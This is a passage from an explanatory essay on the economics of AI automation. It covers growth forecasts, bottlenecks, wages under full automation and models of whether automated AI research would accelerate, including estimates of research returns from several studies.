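A second set of simulations assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones presented updated results in a May 2026 talk, under the label "Moore's Law Everywhere". The table compares the drafts, showing income relative to what it would be if the old trend continued.

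| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pace: extra income in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past pace: extra income in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer pace: growth in 2040 | | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computer pace: income in 2040 | | 2.4 times trend | 3.2 times trend |

The results for the past pace have hardly changed, although Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March and their minimum gap between machines and people fell from 5 points to about 3. The choice between the two paces affects the results far more than any of these revisions.

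### How far to trust the numbers

The weakest part of the evidence is the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti estimated with ChatGPT. They admitted in January that relying on ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, crowding explains much less of past growth, and the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The economy-wide data would then give almost no support to the claim that machines improve much faster than people, though a gap of about 2 points would remain in computers and retail. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half, so the headline estimate of 87 per cent has been less stable than it appears.

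The long-run forecast is even more sensitive. On the path where the human share shrinks towards zero, the strength of the flywheel is roughly

(0.5 + automation rate/0.7) / 3

where 0.5 is the yearly improvement of people in per cent and 3 is the growth of total output, including population growth. Above one, growth eventually explodes. Below one, it settles at a constant rate. Jones and Tonetti's full calculation gives 0.95, which implies that income per person would eventually grow by 19 per cent a year, though it would take a very long time to get there. An automation rate of 2 per cent, the approximate figure in their January slides, gives 1.12 and an explosion. Half the March estimate gives 0.57, and growth of about 1.3 per cent a year for ever. A difference of 0.3 points in an answer from ChatGPT is enough to move the model from one kind of future to another. I would be wrong to read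 much into anything it implies about the twenty-second century.

 The forecasts for the next few decades are sturdier, since they barely changed between drafts.

These results rest on past data, however. The data for individual industries mostly end in 2017 and those for the whole economy in 2023, as Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out. The post argues that AI has since broken the trend, because systems that learn generally can move from one task to the next without anyone designing a new machine for each. Its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about robots and very little about economics. They expect people to go on for decades comforting confused dementia patients at night, rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks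 growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

A low σ makes any scarce input a bottleneck, including energy and land, so σ still matters once the weak links are no longer human. Bayesian Investor claims otherwise, but the same post expects energy to limit growth after 2030. However, an economy can build more power stations when energy is scarce, and it has no equivalent way to add people.

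Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so nobody can aim research at a bottleneck. A firm that has automated nine tasks out of ten has a strong incentive to automate the tenth. This criticism is fair, but firms had the same incentive in the past, and the measured automation rate already includes its effects. The objection matters only if AI makes research on bottlenecks more productive than it used to be. Coey thinks it may, since AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

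### Rapid partial automation

Even if some tasks always need people, growth could be very fast for a while. The workshop's tenfold gain is a one-time increase, but if it took 20 years, growth would average 12.2 per cent a year. Over a century, the same gain would mean growth of 2.3 per cent a year, similar to the historical US rate.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* develops this reply with a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI can do more tasks as companies train it with more computing power. The post accepts that some tasks may stay with people, because of legal barriers or because customers prefer a human. For example, several state bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have AI advise a defendant in court. The post therefore permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can take over,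 and simulates world output. In the simulations, double-digit growth starts in 2037 or 2038 if the cap is 60 per cent or higher, and in 2044 if it is 40 per cent.

| Tasks AI can ever do | Years of double-digit growth | Peak growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no end | 85% |
| 95% | 47 | 71% |
| 90% | 34 | 60% |
| 80% | 14 | 44% |
| 60% | 10 | 23% |
| 40% | 5 | 12% |
| 20% | 0 | 6% |

The bottlenecks eventually limit growth, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's second path, but the boom still lasts 34 years when AI can never do a tenth of all tasks. In another set of simulations, AI can eventually do every task, but 10 to 50 per cent of tasks need a thousand to a billion times more computing power than the rest. Growth still peaks at 35 to 75 per cent a year, sometimes well before the last task is automated.

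The dates and peaks deserve little trust. The model lets AI take over a task soon after a large enough training run, with few of the delays that firms face when they reorganise work. The logic, though, is sound, and nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model contradicts it. The two sides mainly disagree about speed. (*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a further model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which automation that advances fast enough can outrun the bottlenecks altogether.)

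In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Under the crowding formula, with σ at 0.3 and plentiful machines, growth of 4.5 per cent would require machines to take over about 3 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is almost twice the historical rate for US business, but the rate in the software industry was 3.2 per cent between 1987 and 2017. Growth of 10 per cent would require a rate of nearly 7 per cent, and even in the computer industry the rate was only 4.2 per cent.

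Workers would have to move just as quickly. At the historical pace, automating half of the remaining human tasks takes about 40 years, roughly the length of a career, so much of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire and younger ones train for something else. At 7 per cent a year it takes about ten years, and most of the people displaced would have to learn new work mid-career. If they could not, output would rise far less, as it does in the workshop when nobody else can do the tenth task.

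## What changes when machines can do every task in production

Once machines can do the last task in the ten-task workshop, the owner can meet any shortage by buying another machine.

### Output in proportion to machines

In the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A K^a L^(1−a), a better tool for workers multiplies L, while automation raises a, the exponent on capital. The table shows what happens when an economy doubles its machines but keeps the same workforce and technology.

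| a | Change in output | Change in output per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | +26% | −37% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 0.9 | +87% | −7% |
| 1 | +100% | none |

As long as a is below one, output per machine keeps falling until upkeep absorbs all investment and growth stops. When a equals one, L drops out and the function becomes

Y = A K

Here A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. People can still work, and what they make adds to the total, but the machines no longer need them. If the economy turns a share s of its output into new machines, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, then

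growth rate = s × A − d

No term on the right-hand side depends on the size of the economy, so growth continues at the same rate even without more workers or better technology.

How fast a fully automated economy grows depends on how much it saves, how much output its capital produces and how quickly that capital wears out. Suppose two such economies both save 25 per cent of output. In the first, yearly output is a third of the capital stock and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, so growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3 per cent. In the second, yearly output equals the capital stock and 10 per cent wears out, so growth is 0.25 − 0.10, or 15 per cent. The first economy doubles in 21 years, which few people would call a transformation, while the second doubles in five.

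### What makes growth fast or slow

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. That number depends largely on the cost of a machine that can do one person's work. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the United States, which is based on 165 million workers and a capital stock of $70 trillion, output would equal the capital stock if such a machine cost about $27,000, and would be a third of it if the machine cost about $130,000.

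Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a machine worker would cost $15,000, based on the computing that a human brain might do. At that price, an economy that saved 20 per cent of its output would grow by 30 per cent a year, which is their threshold for "explosive" growth. The estimate is too low because, by the arithmetic in their footnote, $15,000 pays for about one year of computing, whereas the formula needs the price of a machine that stays in use. The chip they have in mind lasts three years, which brings the cost to about $45,000, half of it for electricity. Many jobs would also need a robot body, and they put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000. At a combined $145,000 per machine worker, the economy would be close to the 3.3 per cent case.

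The prices of computing and robots will fall. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, and robots should get cheaper as factories build more of them. But nobody knows how much computing it takes to do the work of a human brain, and the high estimate Erdil and Besiroglu cite is ten times the one they use.

How long machines last matters as much as their price. If a quarter of the machines in the economy growing at 15 per cent a year wore out each year instead of a tenth, replacing them would use up all of the economy's savings, and growth would be zero. An economy that depends on chips with a three-year life therefore has to be very productive to avoid shrinking.

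The saving rate can also make a large difference to growth. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. Annual output is half of the capital stock, 10 per cent of capital wears out each year, and households respond to the high return on capital by saving 56 per cent of output. Growth settles at 18 per cent a year, but with 25 per cent saving it would be only 2.5 per cent. A saving rate of 56 per cent is high compared with the 40 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu mention East Asian countries have achieved.

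Workers' savings pay for some of today's investment, so automation that cuts wages early can reduce the funds available for further automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income of machines alone can pay for further automation. An economy might be technically able to automate everything well before it reaches that point. But Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on income from capital currently save a larger share of their income than wage earners do, so a shift of income towards owners could raise total saving, though it might not if the owners are mostly retired people spending their savings.

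### Machines that build machines

So far A has stayed constant. But if people go on doing research as they do now, technology will keep improving and make every machine more productive. If output per unit of capital rises by 2 per cent a year, it doubles in 35 years. By then, growth has risen from 3.3 to 11.7 per cent in the first economy and from 15 to 40 per cent in the second. Steady progress in technology produces steady growth while production needs people, but makes growth accelerate once machines can do every task.

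This is why Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone can raise growth greatly, even if research still depends on people. They also expect firms to put more effort into improving machines, since labour would no longer limit output, so growth in the slow case would be slow mainly at the beginning.

They also show that full automation does not require machines to become cheaper. If a machine that does a person's work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. A machine that costs ten times too much today would become worth buying after about 116 years of wage growth at 2 per cent a year. Full automation therefore depends more on whether such machines are possible than on how much they are forecast to cost.

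Robots might be able to build other robots before they can produce everything consumers want. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines alone make machines, but consumer goods still need people. Suppose consumer goods are made according to a Cobb–Douglas production function in which capital has an exponent of one third. If capital grows by 15 per cent a year, consumption then grows by about 5 per cent a year, and workers keep two thirds of the income from making those goods. If the tasks left to people are harder to replace than this function assumes, they hold consumption back however many robots there are. Trammell and Korinek report little sign so far of this kind of growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

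Erdil and Besiroglu also argue from increasing returns. Doubling every factory, machine and worker should double output, because the economy could build a copy of everything it has. It would not need to copy its ideas, since any number of factories can use the same design. If it also improved its technology, output would more than double.

To see when this feeds on itself, suppose output rises by 1 per cent and the economy spends 1 per cent more on both machines and research. On the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues, the extra research eventually improves technology by 0.32 per cent. The extra machines raise output by b per cent, where b is the combined exponent on all accumulable inputs. If

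b + 0.32 > 1

the original rise of 1 per cent leads to a further rise of more than 1 per cent, and growth keeps accelerating. So b has to exceed 0.68. With capital's exponent at one third, the sum is only about 0.65, but full automation of production would bring b close to one.

This argument depends on more than automated production, so its margin is less comfortable than it looks. Spending 1 per cent more on research raises research effort by 1 per cent only if the economy can expand its supply of researchers, which in the long run requires machines to do research as well. The calculation with machine workers does not need this assumption, so it is the better guide to what automating production does by itself.

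### Land, energy and building time

An economy of machines still needs land, energy and materials, some of which are in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek therefore give natural resources a small exponent. Resources currently earn less than 5 per cent of income. If their share were 5 per cent after full automation, capital's exponent, a, would be 0.95, and the earlier formula for long-run growth, g/(1−a), would put output growth at twenty times the growth of technology. With technology improving by 1.33 per cent a year, output would eventually grow by about 27 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent when a is one third.

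"Eventually" here means after a very long time. If the 3.3 per cent economy had this resource share and this rate of technical progress, its growth would start at about 4.5 per cent and still be just below 10 per cent after fifty years.

The more serious problem is the assumption that resources keep a constant share of income. It implies that the economy can always use less land and energy per unit of output by adding machines. Even without technical progress, capital in the 3.3 per cent economy could grow about 27,000-fold before growth stopped, which is hard to believe. The present low share is also weak evidence, because resources may be cheap only while labour is the scarcer input. Trammell and Korinek accept that if resources are hard to replace, their share of income will rise until they limit growth.

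Judging by physical quantities, resources leave room for a few decades of very fast growth but probably not for a century of it. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy in sunlight reaching the earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. If energy use grew in step with output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 61 years of growth at 15 per cent a year, or 260 years at 3.3 per cent. Land could run short sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for about 30 years of growth at 15 per cent if every unit of output needs as much built-up land as now. Better technology would extend these periods, but practical limits would arrive before all habitable land was built up.

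Building the machines also takes time, but in the growth formula savings become working machines at once. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that delays of a few years would reduce growth only a little. As a precedent, they point to China, which sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and reached about 15 per cent at its fastest. But China was catching up and could install equipment that richer countries had already developed. A fully automated economy would have to match China's best rate year after year with factories of a kind nobody has built before. That seems possible, since the machines could help to build the factories, but China's example is only modest evidence that an economy could sustain 15 per cent growth, and it is not evidence that one could reach 30 per cent.

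### Wages while some tasks need people

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. Automation therefore raises the average wage only if output per worker grows proportionally faster than labour's share falls. The outcome differs sharply between an economy that always needs some human work and one that does not.

If people always keep some essential tasks, those tasks become scarce and well paid. In Jones and Tonetti's (2026) scenario where people keep the last few tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and almost all income goes to workers, because the machines' tasks have become so cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking the machines' work might remain a human task.

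Pay also stays high only if there are not too many people for the remaining work. Korinek and Suh show this by comparing the number of machines available for each automated task with the number of workers available for each human one. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and enough machines to do the work of 900 people. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, each automated task has machinery equal to about 11 workers, while each human task has only five people. People are scarcer, so a worker earns more than a machine that does one worker's work. If machines can do 90 tasks, both numbers are ten. If they can do more than 90, there are more people than the remaining tasks can use, so some people take jobs that a machine could do and earn no more than the machine would. Since workers can move between jobs, everyone's wage falls to that level.

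Wages can collapse before the last task is automated. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks.

More machines push this threshold back, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of it:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year.
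- If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete.
- If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long list of harder tasks, wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

These simulations treat all workers as interchangeable, but real workers would not all gain or lose together. Someone whose skills machines cannot yet match may be doing very well while others compete with software. Edhan and Hellman describe how, close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A healthy average wage among people with jobs could therefore be misleading.

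### Wages when machines can do everything

Under full automation, the cost of a machine that does the same work puts a ceiling on every wage. If software can do a bookkeeper's job for $30,000 a year, no firm has a reason to pay a bookkeeper more. The wage stays above zero because the computing has other uses and so still costs money, which the firm saves by hiring a human bookkeeper.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out this ceiling for an economy where AI can do all work given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, which can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people can still do some of it alongside them. Machines may never do some supplementary work, but its pay has a ceiling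 too, because firms would automate it if people became more expensive than the computing needed to replace them.

The ceiling can be high if a job is hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical tasks that need enormous computing power. People keep those tasks for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income as long as computing power remains too scarce to replace people.

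Korinek and Suh seem to disagree with Restrepo about what happens to wages. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, the wage falls 64 per cent under full automation, from 1.40 to 0.50. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. They would do so if it paid better, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high as what they could earn inside it.

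The apparent disagreement comes from different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, so his guarantee covers only what people could earn without machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation also equals what workers would earn if no task were automated. But today's workers earn more than that because they work with machines that cannot operate without them. Full automation removes this advantage, so Restrepo's guarantee does not protect today's wages. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee is also weakened because people in the zone would have to compete with machines for any other scarce resource they needed, such as land.

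The 64 per cent fall is not a forecast either. Trammell and Korinek point out that existing data are consistent with many different wages after full automation, because nobody can observe how productive people will be compared with machines that do not yet exist. They also describe how wages could fall even as output grows. Workers need equipment, and if robots offer a better return, investors move money from equipping people to building robots. If capital's exponent in the production function for human work is one third, wages rise only if the technology that people use improves more than half as fast as the robots do. If robots improve by 6 per cent a year, that technology must improve by more than 3 per cent a year.

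A fixed supply of natural resources makes things worse for workers. As machines multiply, each machine and each worker has less land and energy to work with. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy where a fixed resource earns a tenth of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks still need people.

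### Rising wages and a vanishing share

Wages can still rise while labour's share falls towards zero, because total output may grow much faster than wages. The table starts with machines producing 40 and people earning 60. Machine output then grows by 15 per cent a year and wages by 2 per cent, as might happen if better technology made both people and machines more productive.

| | Machine output | Total wages | Labour's share |
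|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| After 10 years | 162 | 73 | 31% |
| After 20 years | 655 | 89 | 12% |
| After 30 years | 2,648 | 109 | 4% |

After thirty years, workers earn about 80 per cent more than at the start, but almost everything the economy produces belongs to the owners of machines. If wages did not grow at all, labour's share would be only slightly lower, at about 2 per cent. The share is therefore a poor measure of how well workers live.

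A mild version of this has already happened. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that labour's share of US income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. They estimate that the falling share contributed 16 per cent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output by enough to compensate. This estimate deserves little weight, since their equation gives a different effect if capital is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Still, wages can rise while labour's share falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers labour's share once σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, exceeds one, but lowers the wage only once σ exceeds a second, higher value.

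People might also keep a larger share of income because customers want a person to do the work. Computers play better chess than any human, but Erdil and Besiroglu observe that top players still earn money from tournaments. If consumers always spent 5 per cent of their income on things that only a person could provide, such as live sport or a human priest, labour's share would settle at 5 per cent. If output also grew 100-fold, total wages would be about eight times as high as when labour received 60 per cent of the original output.

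Restrepo doubts that such preferences will survive. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better medical system because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people care mostly about the result, but much less so for sport, where watching people compete is the point. Trammell and Korinek compare human work to horses and sailing boats, which lost most of their practical uses without total spending on them falling towards zero. This is only partly encouraging, because steady spending on human work would still be a shrinking share of a rapidly growing economy.

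Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh find that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but that the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have produced. It might therefore be easier to let machines do the work and share the proceeds. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. Autor and Kausik cite Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund so that its citizens benefit from a resource that needs very little of their labour.

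## When automated research sustains its own acceleration

Once machines can do every task in production, an economy can make up for any shortage of workers by investing in more machines. Automated research faces a further obstacle because ideas get harder to find. Jones's 1995 model of research shows how fast research capacity must grow to overcome this.

### The research equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI capability or work that a given amount of computing delivers. Better algorithms have raised it quickly. Between 2019 and 2026 they cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If R is research effort and c is a constant, the rate at which A improves is

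dA/dt = c R^p A^(1−b)

The exponent p measures the gain from more simultaneous effort. With p at 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 52 per cent faster, not 100 per cent, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = c R^p / A^b

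With b at 0.4, doubling A cuts its growth rate by 24 per cent if research effort stays the same. To keep the growth rate constant, R^p has to rise as fast as A^b.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = p/b, measures the returns to research. If research effort rises permanently by 1 per cent, technology is eventually r per cent higher. The 0.35 that Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy is an estimate of r.

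### A constant uplift

Suppose a company has p = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so r = 1.5. It has been expanding its research staff steadily, and its software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. It then gives its researchers an AI tool that multiplies their output by a constant research uplift, m. If m is 2, the growth rate of software efficiency immediately rises by 52 per cent. But the growing staff cannot sustain this rate, because faster progress makes the remaining ideas get harder to find more quickly. The growth rate is 19 per cent above its old level after one year, 8 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three.

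In the long run, A is m^r times what it would have been without the tool, which here is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. At one doubling every 4.5 months, that puts the company less than seven months ahead, which is as long as it would have taken to double its research effort by hiring. Even a tool that made every researcher ten times as productive would put the company only about 22 months ahead, and its progress would then return to the old rate.

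A constant uplift therefore has a level effect, even when r is well above 1.

### An uplift that grows with the software

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with a constant times A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(p−b)

If p is larger than b, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth stays constant, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. Acceleration is self-sustaining when r is above 1, because progress gets faster without more human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

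With p at 0.6 and b at 0.4, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.9 and the third 3.4. Adding up all the later doublings gives a total that approaches

4.5 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 35 months

Taken literally, the model implies that the software becomes infinitely efficient in just under three years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on such models believes this part of them. He also shows that this result depends on the exact formula. If each AI researcher's productivity rose only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, progress would keep accelerating but never become infinite. The earlier part of the path is more informative. The first ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take 26 months, compared with 45 months at a constant pace.

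AI may take over only some research tasks. Call the automated share f, weighted by importance, and suppose that tasks combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function. With a constant number of human researchers, R then rises in proportion to A^f, and growth in proportion to A^(fp−b). Growth accelerates if

f × r > 1

The table applies this to r of 1.5. Every row starts with a doubling that takes 4.5 months.

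| Share of research automated | f × r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.32 times | 55 months | 211 months |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.07 times | 8.4 months | 63 months |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.95 times | 2.7 months | 36 months |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.87 times | 1.3 months | 26 months |

With r at 1.5, growth rises once AI does more than two thirds of research tasks. Below that threshold, AI only slows the decline in growth. Research can therefore sustain its own acceleration while people still do nearly a third of the work, provided that they do not become a bottleneck.

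That is a strong proviso. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below one, the automated tasks lose importance as AI work becomes abundant, just as machine tasks did in Baumol's example. A company that had automated 80 per cent of its research might accelerate for a few doublings and then fall back below the threshold, unless AI kept taking over the remaining tasks.

Under the same condition, whether progress sustains itself depends on how much the uplift grows as the software improves, and little on how large the uplift already is. With r at 1.5, the uplift has to rise by at least 59 per cent each time software efficiency doubles. If a company's uplift stays at ten, the company is heading back to its old growth rate. A rise from 1.1 to 1.8 over one doubling puts a company above the threshold, at least for the moment, although an uplift of 1.8 gives researchers much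 less help than an uplift of ten.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known case for such a feedback loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good concluded, in a passage that Ord quotes, that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

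The step from the first machine to a better one is sound, but the argument does not establish how large the next improvement will be or how long it will take. Successive machines can keep getting better at an ever slower pace.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. So progress slows, even though every generation of AI builds a better one.

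If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds eight months. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first version and 1.7 in the second. Good's premises hold in both versions, so they do not guarantee an explosion. He also needed to show that r is above 1, and nothing in his argument bears on this. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something else holds research back.

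Good might fairly have objected that he was writing about smarter machines, while the example only has more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, observe that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not substitute for one genius. If so, research effort might rise more than in proportion to software efficiency. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raised research effort by 1.5 per cent. Progress would still accelerate only if r exceeded a threshold, but that threshold would fall to two thirds.

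Good also predicted that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which could happen without acceleration. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year.

Such a fast start is possible because full automation could bring a huge one-off increase in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run AIs that do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. If it needed a thousand times as much for each day of expert work, the low end of the range would fall to 2,000 researchers.

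Even when r starts above 1, it cannot stay there for ever, because software on a fixed set of chips must eventually reach a physical limit. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses human population as a precedent for long acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. A larger population found better ways to grow food, which fed still more people. That acceleration has since ended, largely because families chose to have fewer children, so a feedback loop can also stop for reasons mostly unrelated to physical limits.

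### How researchers estimate r

When technology and research effort both grow steadily, the simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to the US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimate 0.32, and a more elaborate statistical method gives 0.25. If AI research were like the average of all research, automating it on fixed hardware would fall far short of self-sustaining acceleration.

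Returns in software seem to be higher. The table gives central estimates from two sources, with the US economy for comparison. The first is Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The second is Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Technology | Measure of research effort | r |
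|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
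| Language models | Number of papers | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.5 |

The chess estimate has the best data behind it. Developers of the chess program Stockfish test every proposed change, so Erdil and colleagues could track both its improvement and the number of tests over time. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error (0.15) above the estimate. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against acceleration.

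The evidence from Stockfish is weak for other reasons too. A count of tests measures computing at least as much as human thought, and an automated research workforce would supply mainly thought. The count also omits the decades that researchers elsewhere spent developing neural networks, which abruptly improved Stockfish when its developers added them in 2020. And Stockfish only plays chess, while AI research has to improve systems that do almost everything.

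For computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and logic problems, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It started with a wide range of possible values for r and used that rate to narrow the range. A single growth rate is not enough to test whether the research equation fits a field, so these estimates depend heavily on the equation being right. In computer vision, the 90 per cent range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

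Forethought uses such figures to estimate r for AI research as a whole. It adds a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, which typically became 28 per cent more efficient a year while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. It then raises its estimate because the data miss some sources of progress, such as better ways of using a model after training and entirely new abilities, each of which could up to double r. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because an automated workforce might have only a fixed amount of computing for experiments.

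These adjustments are in a reasonable direction, but they are as large as the quantity they adjust, and none is based on a measurement. The final range runs from half to twice the threshold, so it gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other. In *Once AI Research is Automated*, Forethought therefore puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent.

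Ho and Whitfill repeat the estimation using the number of papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models are the only field whose whole 90 per cent range, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies above the threshold. The wider of the other two ranges runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort because ideas spread between fields. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", a way of linking the layers of a neural network that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the work that went into them. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimate research effort from OpenAI's spending on computing, which grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year. They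 give computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and find that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, and dividing its growth rate by that of research effort, on a logarithmic scale, gives an r of 0.96.

This second estimate leaves out universities and other companies, whose discoveries OpenAI also uses. If their research effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, the true r is higher. But computing power grew throughout the period, and some of the apparent improvement in software may have depended on that growth. If so, research on fixed hardware would have a lower r than the historical record suggests. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of experimental compute could cut each of their estimates to a third of its value, which would put them all below 1.

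The threshold also requires a measure of how much computing it takes to use a model, because the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on it. Most of the AI data in these studies instead show how much computing it takes to train a model. More efficient training can produce a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers such a gain is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, and describe the assumption as potentially questionable.

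A still more basic problem is that research effort may not explain past progress. When Erdil and colleagues tested Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, they could not reject the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research probably does matter and the measure is bad, in which case the estimate of r based on it is not very reliable either.

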